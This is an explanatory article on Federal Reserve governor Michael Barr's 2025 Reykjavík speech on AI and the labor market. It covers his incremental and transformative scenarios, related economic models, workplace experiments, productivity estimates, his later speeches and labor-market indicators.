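# Michael Barr's 2025 speech on artificial intelligence and the labor market

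## What is the speech, and how was it received?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market: A Scenario-Based Approach* is a speech that Michael S. Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave in Reykjavík, Iceland, on 9 May 2025. It is about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect workers, above all generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images. Barr described two scenarios. In the incremental scenario, AI spreads gradually, or advances quickly and then levels off, and mostly changes jobs rather than ending them. In the transformative scenario, AI takes over a broad range of existing work, and the economy may need much less human labor. Barr did not say how likely either scenario was, and he noted in a footnote that the views were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues.

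Barr spoke to an audience of mostly central bankers and academic economists at the Reykjavík Economic Conference. The Central Bank of Iceland and Northwestern University's Center for International Macroeconomics held the invitation-only event at the Harpa concert hall on 8 and 9 May. Most of the proceedings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, but the organizers streamed Barr's keynote live. Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg moderated questions afterwards. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had spoken earlier that morning. Adriana Kugler, another Federal Reserve governor, followed Barr with a talk on how to assess maximum employment.

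Barr gave the speech in May 2025 as a Federal Reserve governor with a vote on interest rates, though some pages give him a title he no longer held. He joined the Federal Reserve Board in July 2022 as vice chair for supervision, the official who leads its oversight of banks. On 6 January 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that he would give up that post by 28 February and stay on as a governor. Barr explained that a dispute over the position could be "a distraction from our mission". The conference biography confirms that 28 February was his last day in the role. The cover of the Federal Reserve's text of the speech lists him as "Member", but the web page of the Bank for International Settlements, which republishes central bankers' speeches, still lists him as vice chair for supervision.

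Congress has given the Federal Reserve two goals for monetary policy, maximum employment and stable prices, which economists call the dual mandate. No statute specifies what level of employment counts as the maximum, so policymakers have to estimate it. The estimate depends on how easily workers and vacancies are matched, which AI could change. Lower interest rates can help when people lose work because spending is weak, but they help much less when a machine now does the job. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, writes in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (2026) that the spread of AI makes it harder to distinguish passing fluctuations from lasting shifts in the economy. Barr thought that monetary policymakers would not be the main people to address most of the large social questions, such as how to share the gains from AI.

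### The ideas behind the scenarios

Barr described AI as a likely "general purpose technology", like railroads, electricity or computers. Such a technology spreads widely, keeps improving, and prompts complementary progress in many industries that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in a 1995 paper that Barr cites. Past examples raised productivity dramatically, but the label does not establish how large the gain from AI will be or when it will arrive. In a footnote, Barr cites Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who expects only modest productivity effects over ten years.

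He was more tentative about a stronger idea, that AI "may be shaping up" to be an "invention of a method of inventing". The phrase comes from Zvi Griliches, who applied it in 1957 to hybrid corn. Breeders could use hybridization to develop a suitable variety for one region after another, so its value lay in the further inventions it made possible. On this view, AI could speed up research and development. If it helps researchers find new tools, it could keep growth higher for much longer than if it only made today's work cheaper, which would raise output once.

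Drawing on work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, Barr treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some easier to automate than others. AI can replace a person in one task, complement the person in another, and create new tasks. A lawyer who uses a chatbot for legal research, for instance, still has clients to advise, and somebody may find work checking the chatbot's output. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the relative size of these effects, so the framework alone does not predict which will happen. Barr added the qualification that humans will perform the new tasks "at least initially".

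The fear that machines will make workers redundant is at least as old as the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked looms in the early nineteenth century. Economists usually answer that this fear rests on the "lump of labor fallacy", the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. Barr shared their scepticism. He pointed out that computers and robots now do many tasks that people did in the 1950s, yet the unemployment rate is similar and a larger share of the population is in the labor force. But he thought it worth asking whether this time may be different, because of what AI might become able to do and how widely it can be used.

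That is a fair reason to reopen the question, and the case is stronger than Barr made it. Throughout the decades he compared, there were plenty of valuable things that only people could do, so the record is weak evidence about an economy where that stops being true. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, develops this argument in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). He grants that people and machines will always have different comparative advantages, and so can always gain from trade, but nothing guarantees that the terms will stay good for people. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some things, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. Someone who rejects the lump of labor fallacy can therefore still worry about what human work will pay.

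### Where the two scenarios came from

Barr had first used the two scenarios three months earlier, on 18 February 2025, when he was still vice chair for supervision. In *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*, a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, he described one scenario in which generative AI mainly helps people do what they already do, and another in which it gains capabilities that reshape whole industries. To illustrate the difference, he suggested thinking of AI in the second scenario as the scientist directing the research rather than just a tool for analyzing data.

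The February speech covered medicine, education, manufacturing, fusion energy and finance, and gave the labor force about one paragraph in each of its two hypotheticals. In Reykjavík, Barr kept the structure, dropped most of the finance material and expanded those two paragraphs into the main text. In February he had also warned that, under incremental progress, investors might find they had paid for breakthroughs that never came, and he recalled the bankruptcies and recession after the dot-com boom. The Reykjavík speech omitted this warning, though a related idea returned a year later as his stalled scenario.

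"Scenarios are not predictions of the future," Barr told the Council, and he expected elements of both scenarios to occur at different rates in different industries. This is slightly at odds with the Reykjavík speech, where he asked how we will know "which world we're living in", as if only one scenario could come true. He did acknowledge there that adoption would vary by occupation and industry. But if call centers transform while hospitals change slowly, neither scenario describes the whole economy, and the two are more useful as the ends of a range.

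In a footnote to his account of the method, Barr also referred readers to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. The paper is a mathematical model, and its results turn on how hard human work is to automate. Korinek and Suh break work down into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the duties in a job description, and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing power a machine needs to carry out the task. In their simulations, total output is

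$$Y = \frac{A}{\int \frac{1}{y(i)}\,d\Phi(i)}$$

where *A* is the general level of productivity, *y(i)* is the amount done of tasks with complexity *i*, and *Φ(i)* is the share of all tasks no more complex than that. The general version of the formula has a further parameter for how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5, which yields the simple form above and makes tasks complements: a shortage of one holds back the rest. Machines can do any task below a certain complexity, exactly as well as people, and that frontier rises exponentially. Above it only people can do the work.

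Workers earn more than machines as long as there is enough capital to cover all the tasks that machines can do, since people can then concentrate on the rest. This requires the ratio of capital to labor to exceed *Φ/(1 − Φ)*, where *Φ* is now the share of tasks that machines can do. The paper's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital and one of labor. If capital stayed at that level, the condition would fail once machines could do about 82 percent of tasks. Some people would then compete with machines for the same work, and wages would drop to what a machine earns. With the paper's parameters, wages would fall from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5, or by nearly two thirds, well before automation is complete. But capital grows because automation makes investment more profitable, and the new machines make human labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or the stock of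 capital advances faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Decline by about 1 percent a year and never run out | Output grows about 2 percent a year; total wages rise roughly in step |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year |
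| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | A large share goes quickly, a long tail remains | Wages collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |

Barr's scenarios are less specific than Korinek and Suh's, with no dates, growth rates or wage paths. But he spent much of his speech on unemployment, retraining and mismatches between skills and vacancies, which are the first things a central bank with an employment goal would ask about. Korinek and Suh's model cannot represent these, because in it everyone's labor finds a use and only pay adjusts.

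Korinek and Suh also disagree with Barr about new occupations, which he expected in both of his scenarios. They accept that new jobs appear but regard them as new combinations of old atomistic tasks. For example, writing prompts for a chatbot consists of defining an aim, drafting, reading and evaluating, all of which people did long before chatbots. If they are right, a new occupation protects workers only when it includes something machines still cannot do.

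Barr's transformative scenario is a poor match for the AGI cases. He expected some human jobs to persist for a time because they are hard to automate, because customers want a person, or because the law requires one. An economy that keeps enough of these jobs looks more like the scenario with a bout of automation, in which wages recover. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs reserved for humans, such as priests and judges, can keep wages growing even when machines could technically do everything. Barr thought that the number of such jobs might shrink as technology, tastes and regulation changed. He did not say how far, though the long-run outlook for pay depends heavily on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Korinek and Suh's paper among its references.

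### Reception

News coverage on the day was mostly about tariffs. Barr had opened with five paragraphs on the US economy and said that the recent tariff increases would probably raise inflation and slow growth, and might leave the Federal Reserve facing higher unemployment at the same time. Ann Saphir's Reuters report, *Fed's Barr: tariffs to boost inflation, slow growth later this year*, AFP's *Trump tariffs 'without modern precedent': US Fed official*, and ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Barr warns tariffs could increase inflation, unemployment* do not mention AI. Evan Ryser of the financial news service MNI named the speech's topic in *Fed's Barr Says Monetary Policy In A Good Position* and quoted one sentence about monitoring AI. Of these reports, American Banker's *Fed's Barr expects high inflation, slow growth from tariffs* covered AI most fully, in its last three paragraphs, but did not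 describe the two scenarios.

The timing explains much of this. President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, the Federal Reserve had left interest rates unchanged two days before the speech, and, as Saphir noted, Barr had not commented on monetary policy for about a year. This gave reporters an obvious story, so their choice of it doesn't show what they thought of his remarks on AI.

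Notices that did concern AI were few and mostly brief. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), an MIT research center noted that Barr had cited work by its economists Acemoglu and David Autor, and the San Francisco Fed listed the speech on its website. The longest notice was *Fed Vice Chair Barr Warns AI Could Reshape Labor Market* (2025), an article by Jeremy Werner for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems. It is not a reliable guide to the speech, because Werner used Barr's old title, called the scenarios a "forecast", and attributed to Barr a closing remark about labor, inequality and central banking that does not appear in the published text.

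Substantive criticism of the Reykjavík speech itself is hard to find. Acemoglu's argument that productivity gains will be modest bears on its premises but predates it. Later discussion has tended to focus on Barr's next major speech on the subject, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, in which he set out three scenarios in New York on 17 February 2026. This time the press led with AI. Axios' *Fed governor Barr: 3 ways AI could shake up the labor market* (2026) went through the scenarios one by one. In May 2026 Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, gave a keynote on AI and monetary policy at the Reykjavík conference where Barr had spoken a year before. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality…* refers to Barr's New York speech and not to his Reykjavík one.

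## What happens to jobs, pay and productivity in each scenario?

### The incremental scenario

In the incremental scenario, either businesses adopt AI at what Barr called "a brisk, but not a breathless, pace", or progress starts fast and levels off as computing power, new training data or energy runs short. Most occupations change but survive. A programmer, for example, leaves routine code to an AI tool and spends the time on harder problems. Barr still expected some job losses, and guessed that AI might become cheap and accurate enough to reduce the number of programmers, lawyers or commercial drivers.

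New occupations make up for those losses. Barr's examples were managers of AI agents, safety experts, ethicists, and people who install AI or teach others to use it. Jobs stay plentiful and productivity gains push up real wages. The labor force could grow, because better pay attracts people into work and better health care lets more older and disabled people take jobs.

Much of this depends on the pace of change. Slow change gives workers time to retrain and students time to choose skills that will still pay. On retraining, Barr cited a New York Fed survey of businesses in New York and New Jersey. About half of those that planned to use AI within six months expected to retrain their current staff. This is weak evidence because the figure measures only intentions, and only among firms about to adopt AI. By February 2026 Barr sounded less hopeful, saying that the historical record of efforts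 to help workers through such transitions "is not encouraging".

A slow pace helps less with entry-level work. Barr warned that AI may automate tasks such as reviewing legal documents, which junior staff have traditionally done. Junior staff also learn by doing those tasks. A student can avoid a shrinking occupation, but anyone who wants to be a senior lawyer has to start as a junior one. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors pay for training beginners.

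Pay may also rise less than productivity. Barr expected real wages to rise in this scenario, but he allowed that the labor share might fall. Both can happen at once. If output per hour rises by 20 percent while the labor share drops from 60 to 55 percent, average real pay per hour still rises by 10 percent. The labor share would have to drop to 50 percent for pay not to rise at all.

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI could hold down pay even if it replaces no workers, because spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centers employ very few people for the capital they use, so this shift reduces the demand for labor. Krugman thinks mass unemployment is unlikely, but he expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages. Barr's incremental scenario does not include this combination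 of plentiful jobs and poor pay.

### What the workplace experiments measure

Barr cited research suggesting that generative AI helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor. Experienced professionals graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

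On the second task, people with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and their work was 18 percent better. The gap between strong and weak writers shrank by more than half. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 with ChatGPT.

The gap shrank largely because ChatGPT was now doing the writing, which matters for Barr's argument. Most participants submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher on average than those of raw ChatGPT output. An employer who saw this result might give everyone the tool, or might wonder how many writers the firm needs. Noy and Zhang leave open whether their result points to ChatGPT helping workers or replacing them. They also caution that their tasks suited ChatGPT because they were short and generic and needed no knowledge of a particular company.

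The second study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a large software firm gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. There are signs that agents in this study learned something, since those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant, and some of the improvement remained when the software was down.

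In a newer experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Two of the researchers work for Alibaba. Agents worked faster and customers rated them higher, but customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The weakest agents gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, so the gap between weak and strong agents narrowed partly because the strong ones got worse. Their decline may be because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

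All three studies compare people doing the same work, but much of the inequality in an economy is between occupations, or between people who live on wages and people who own assets. A tool that makes every support agent equally good does not narrow the pay gap between support agents and surgeons, and it may lower the agents' pay. In Noy and Zhang's example of programming, if working with AI still takes an expert, programmers become more productive while remaining scarce, and their wages could rise. If basic knowledge is enough, many more people can do the job, and wages could fall even as productivity rises. Employment depends on how much more programming customers buy once it is cheaper.

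Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or overall demand for labor, and they note that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by developing systems that replace them. Use of AI is also unequal. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited in July 2026, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. This difference widens the gap between these groups if AI mainly helps the people who use it, but if AI mainly replaces its users, the less educated may be safer. The experiments are good early evidence that AI assistance can speed up work, but they tested assistants that draft text for a person. The transformative scenario differs from the incremental one in that AI does the whole job.

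### How much productivity?

The same experiments are an ingredient in forecasts for the whole economy. Acemoglu's estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), rests on a short formula:

$$\text{gain in total factor productivity} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on it by multiplying the share of tasks for which businesses will use AI by the average cost saving on those tasks. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. He assumes that businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the cost saving, he averages the results of the writing and customer-support studies and gets 27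 percent of labor costs. Because labor makes up only a little over half of total costs, this amounts to about 14.4 percent of the cost of a task. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. He then lowers the figure to about 0.53 percent because, he argues, the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

In February 2026 Barr cited a 2025 paper by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The total gain would be 3 to 9 percent, roughly five to fourteen times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent. Barr compared the upper end with the gains from information technology in the late 1990s.

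Both estimates add up savings on individual tasks, so the assumptions about those tasks explain most of the difference. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent per task, a gain of 3 percent would require businesses to use AI for about 21 percent of all tasks. That is practically every task he counted as exposed to AI, and he expected businesses to use it for less than a quarter of those. A gain of 9 percent would require more tasks and larger savings, such as a 30 percent saving on 30 percent of tasks. Filippucci and colleagues reach their higher figures by assuming faster adoption and larger savings, and by including tasks that AI can do once developers build it into other software.

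Acemoglu's assumptions have held up less well, because his figure for exposed tasks reflects what language models could do in 2023, and they have improved a great deal since. Adoption is harder to judge. Barr pointed out that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them, and that manufacturers who adopt new technology often lose productivity before they gain it. Neither calculation includes any effect of AI on the pace of research.

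AI could contribute a lot to productivity without making it grow faster than before. Barr observed in a footnote that the effects of earlier inventions fade, so the economy might need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual rate.

### The transformative scenario

In Barr's transformative scenario, AI would do work such as customer support and medical diagnosis better than people, and advanced robots would take over manual and production jobs. Existing firms would reorganize and lay people off, or lose customers to start-ups in which a few people manage many AI systems. These start-ups would avoid the slow reorganization that held back earlier technologies, because they have no old procedures to dismantle.

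Barr gave examples of jobs that might last for a while. Plumbers and mechanics need dexterity and have to adapt to each situation, though the technology is improving quickly. Patients may prefer a human therapist, and parents a human teacher, at least until they get used to AI. Legal and political systems would probably require human judges and elected officials, unless lawmakers give AI a broader role.

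Legal protection is the only one of these barriers that a society can decide on directly, and the judges it protects are few in number. Barr did not discuss how displaced workers could affect pay in jobs that survive because of dexterity or customers' tastes. If AI displaces drivers and office workers, some will retrain as plumbers or carers, and the extra competition could hold down pay in those jobs.

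Barr expected new occupations in this scenario, especially in managing an economy run largely by AI. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a passage from Korinek that he quoted approvingly, in which AI masters all cognitive work, including "new tasks that don't even exist yet".

Barr distinguished a temporary rise in unemployment from a lasting one. If AI displaces people in a single wave, unemployment falls again as they retrain. If the technology keeps changing faster than they can keep up, new people lose their jobs as others find work, and unemployment stays high. A standard formula makes the difference clearer. When the flows into and out of unemployment balance, the unemployment rate is

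$$u = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

where *s* is the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. Take some made-up round numbers. If *s* is 1 percent and *f* is 24 percent, unemployment is 4 percent. If AI doubles *s* to 2 percent and longer retraining cuts *f* to 18 percent, unemployment settles at 10 percent and stays there for as long as the upheaval lasts. This can happen even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys.

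Barr feared that some workers' earning power might fall so far that paid work was no longer an option. Unemployment figures would not include those who stopped looking for a job. Among those still working, he expected the most highly skilled to gain the most. If owners of capital benefited most, the labor share could "decline precipitously".

| | Incremental scenario | Transformative scenario |
|---|---|---|
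| Employment | Stays high and could rise; some groups face painful transitions | Uncertain; could fall substantially |
| Real wages | Rise with productivity | Largest gains for the most skilled; some people's earning power collapses |
| Inequality | Could narrow within jobs; may widen in favor of the highly educated and owners of capital | Labor share could fall steeply |
| Task for government | Regulate AI, adapt training, update some labor rules | Share the gains widely; adapt institutions to a society in which many people work less |

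### Three scenarios in February 2026

In New York in February 2026, Barr revised both scenarios. He moved the levelling-off from the incremental scenario into a separate one, in which AI progress stalls because training data, electricity or capital runs short, or because investors abruptly stop funding it. AI might still become as common as email, but its boost to productivity would be modest and would fade. The remaining incremental scenario became more optimistic, with productivity growth at least comparable to that of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

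In the stalled scenario, Barr said, the main risk shifts from the labor market to the financial sector. Companies borrow to build data centers because they expect future demand, and some cannot repay if it doesn't appear. He cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and compared the danger to the overbuilding of US railroads in the late nineteenth century and of fiber-optic networks around 2000. Unlike in the dot-com era, he noted, most of the large technology companies now investing are very profitable. A financial crisis would also hurt workers, since such crises usually lead to job losses. Barr returned to these financial risks in a speech on AI and financial stability on 16 November 2026.

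Barr's transformative scenario became darker between his speeches in Reykjavík and New York. In Reykjavík, he described people using AI to "unleash their imagination and creativity" and said it was difficult to know how many jobs would exist. In New York, he called the scenario a "jobless boom", with widespread unemployment at first and, later, a large share of the population "essentially unemployable". Such a boom needs buyers for what the machines produce, and owners of capital could do much of the spending and investing. Growth soars as wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI cases, so the combination is at least coherent.

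Barr also said more than he had before about what he expected. He thought the research so far was more consistent with gradual adoption, though he did not rule out the extremes. His "base case" was that disruption would be painful but relatively short.

News outlets gave rather different impressions of the speech. Axios labelled the scenarios "Gradually", "Rapidly" and "To exhaustion", kept Barr's order, and reported his view that the evidence fitted the first one best. In *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*, published in Fortune, Gioino (2026) started with the jobless boom, which she called "a bit of a doomsday scenario", and left gradual adoption until last. The headline featured the "unemployable" workers, although her opening lines were reassuring. She also turned Barr's description of where jobs might remain into career advice, writing that job seekers' "only solution" in a jobless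 boom would be to specialize in work that AI cannot easily do. The trade publication PYMNTS emphasized a more positive outcome in *Fed Governor Barr Says Firms Using AI Are Moving Staff to Higher-Value Jobs*.

### Who gets the gains?

Barr's first two scenarios differed mainly in the speed of change. In July 2026 he added another factor, the structure of the AI industry. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?*, Barr (2026) described two extremes and did not predict either.

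At one extreme, a few companies dominate. Citing a paper by Korinek and Jai Vipra, Barr said the leading developers have more data and computing power, so they can build better models and use them to speed up their own research. Most of the returns then go to their owners. Other businesses have poorer access to AI, so their productivity grows more slowly and their employees fall behind. Ownership is already very unequal, with the bottom half of US households holding less than 3 percent of the country's wealth.

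At the other extreme, competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity". Start-ups and small businesses can use the best systems, and people without an expensive education get tutoring, programming help and advice. Barr illustrated the benefits with the 40 and 18 percent gains from Noy and Zhang's experiment, although he cited two other papers for those figures. By November he had some evidence for this scenario. IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026) reports that he said at Yale that competition had kept access relatively broad so far and that smaller language models might meet most of the needs of some businesses.

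Cheap AI would limit its sellers' profits, and customers would gain from lower prices. Its effect on workers would depend on whether it helps them or replaces them. Where AI can do a task as well as a person, its price sets a ceiling on what an employer will pay a person to do it, so cheaper AI lowers that ceiling. Broad access could therefore help a small business owner and hurt the bookkeeper she used to employ. Barr partly conceded this, saying that competition alone would not reduce inequality, because labor and capital markets also determine who gains.

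## Which signs would show which scenario is unfolding, and what do they show?

In Reykjavík, Barr proposed four signs to watch: how many businesses use AI, what AI can do, which jobs employers advertise, and how employment changes by occupation and industry. If AI transforms work, these signs should not all change at once. A model has to be capable of a task before businesses can use it to do that task, and employers can stop advertising a job long before the number of people doing it falls.

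### How many businesses use AI?

AI can change a workplace only if someone there uses it, but in May 2025 Barr had just a wide range of estimates for how many businesses did. Across six surveys of firms, between 5 and 40 percent of respondents used AI, though all the surveys showed use rising quickly. Barr attributed the spread partly to differences in samples and questions. Another cause is how surveys weight firms. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, point out that the 5 percent comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which counts small and large firms equally. Surveys that lean towards large firms gave roughly 20 to 40 percent.

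The Census survey is still the most useful for following change, because new results come out every two weeks. In February 2026 Barr cited its December 2025 figure of 17 percent. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the latest figure at 25 percent, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The Census Bureau has changed its question twice, most recently because of an executive order on "Super Intelligence", so figures are comparable only within a row of this table.

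| What the question covers | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7 percent (September 2023) | About 10 percent (late 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3 percent (mid-November 2025) | 24.6 percent (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2 percent (mid-October 2026) | 25.0 percent (1 November 2026) |

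AI use is more common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI by early October, up from about 30 percent in February.

Rising use fits all of Barr's scenarios, even the stalled one, in which AI may become as common as email. A business can tell a survey that it uses AI whether one manager asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter or the company has automated its call center. Barr also wanted to know how AI was affecting operations. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment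 at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

The Census Bureau has asked businesses whether AI changed their total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. These percentages count businesses, not jobs, so a business that cuts a thousand jobs counts as much as one that adds a single job. The figures are also almost a year old.

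### What can AI do?

Barr wanted to monitor AI's capabilities because tests that compare it with people give clues about which activities, and so which occupations, it might automate. In May 2025 he mentioned standardized tests and visual tasks but gave no scores. In February 2026 he said models had matched or beaten people at competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses a measure called a time horizon, which is closer to ordinary work than an exam is. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to the expert's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

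In March 2025, two months before the Reykjavík speech, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth in a year. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

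The individual figures are rough. In early 2026 METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. It has since added longer ones, so the 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks than the earlier estimates. Horizons are clearly getting longer, though, which counts against the version of the stalled scenario in which AI itself stops improving.

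Succeeding half the time on 27-hour tasks does not necessarily mean that AI can replace anyone whose assignments are shorter than that. Half is a low success rate for an employee, and somebody has to find out which attempts failed. Reliability matters even more when one step depends on another. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 90 percent of the time, it finishes the job without an error only 35 percent of the time.

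A computer can also check the answers to the 27-hour tasks, which makes it easier to train models on them. Much paid work can't be checked this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

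Barr pointed to measures of "exposure" that link AI's abilities to occupations. Economists build these measures from descriptions of the tasks in each job. Older versions rely on a judgment about what AI could do. A newer one, from the AI company Anthropic, also considers whether people use AI for a task and whether they hand the task over entirely. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) applies this measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Fewer than 10 percent of workers are in occupations that score 0.4 or more, and 40 percent are in occupations that score zero. A high score does not mean that a job will disappear, since one task that AI cannot do may be enough to keep a person in it.

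### Which jobs are employers advertising?

Barr expected job openings to be a leading indicator, and he wanted to know what kinds of jobs employers were creating and which skills they asked for. He reported no figures in May 2025. Ten months later Liu and Webber, writing as Federal Reserve staff, published a direct test. They took online job advertisements from the data company Lightcast, which collects them from more than 65,000 sources, and asked whether firms advertised fewer jobs after AI use rose. Their model is, in slightly simplified form,

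$$\ln(\text{postings}_{i,t}) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{adoption}_{i,t-k} + \gamma X_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where *i* is a firm, *t* a month, and *k* a delay of one, three, six or twelve months. *X* stands for fixed characteristics such as the firm's state and industry, *τ* for anything that affects all firms in the same month, such as a recession, and *ε* for whatever is left over. If AI reduces hiring, *β* should be negative.

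Liu and Webber measured adoption in two ways. They first used the Census survey's figures for 72 industries from September 2023 to November 2025, counting both firms that used AI and firms that planned to. Seven of the eight estimates of *β* were positive, including the only statistically significant one. The estimates are reassuring but not very precise. At a delay of six months, the usual margin of error allows for anything from about 4 percent fewer to 3 percent more advertisements in an industry where AI use is ten percentage points higher.

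Liu and Webber then looked at more than a million individual firms and counted a firm as an AI adopter if its earlier job advertisements had asked for AI skills. The estimated effect on the number of advertisements was positive at first and faded to zero after twelve months. Even if AI caused all of the increase, which they do not claim, it would have raised the number of advertisements by only 0.04 to 0.13 percent. They regard this as a precise estimate of no effect.

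Firms that advertise for AI specialists are not typical, however. An insurer that buys a ready-made system and stops hiring claims clerks would not count as an adopter, yet it is the kind of firm people worry about. The note also covers total advertisements, so hiring in some occupations could hide losses in others, as Liu and Webber acknowledge.

The New York Fed economists instead compared occupations, tracking advertisements for jobs that scored at least 0.2 on Anthropic's measure against those for other jobs, quarter by quarter from 2018 to 2025. Advertisements for the exposed occupations began to fall relative to the others before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were responsible for the decline, the two groups should have moved together until the release and then separated. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior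 positions moved roughly in parallel. The economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not the main cause.

### Who is losing work?

In Reykjavík, Barr said that AI's effect was "difficult to discern in the employment statistics", but he expected that to change. Three months later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported what may be the first clear evidence of it. The study used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six US workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. Older people in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated where AI mainly automates work. When Barr cited the study in February 2026, he gave software developers and customer service representatives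 as examples.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data through June 2026. They estimate that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed ones. The gap has widened steadily. The economists still find no widespread job losses across the economy. Both results can hold because young workers in exposed occupations are a small group. If they made up 2 percent of all workers, for example, a 19 percent shortfall would amount to less than 0.4 percent of total employment.

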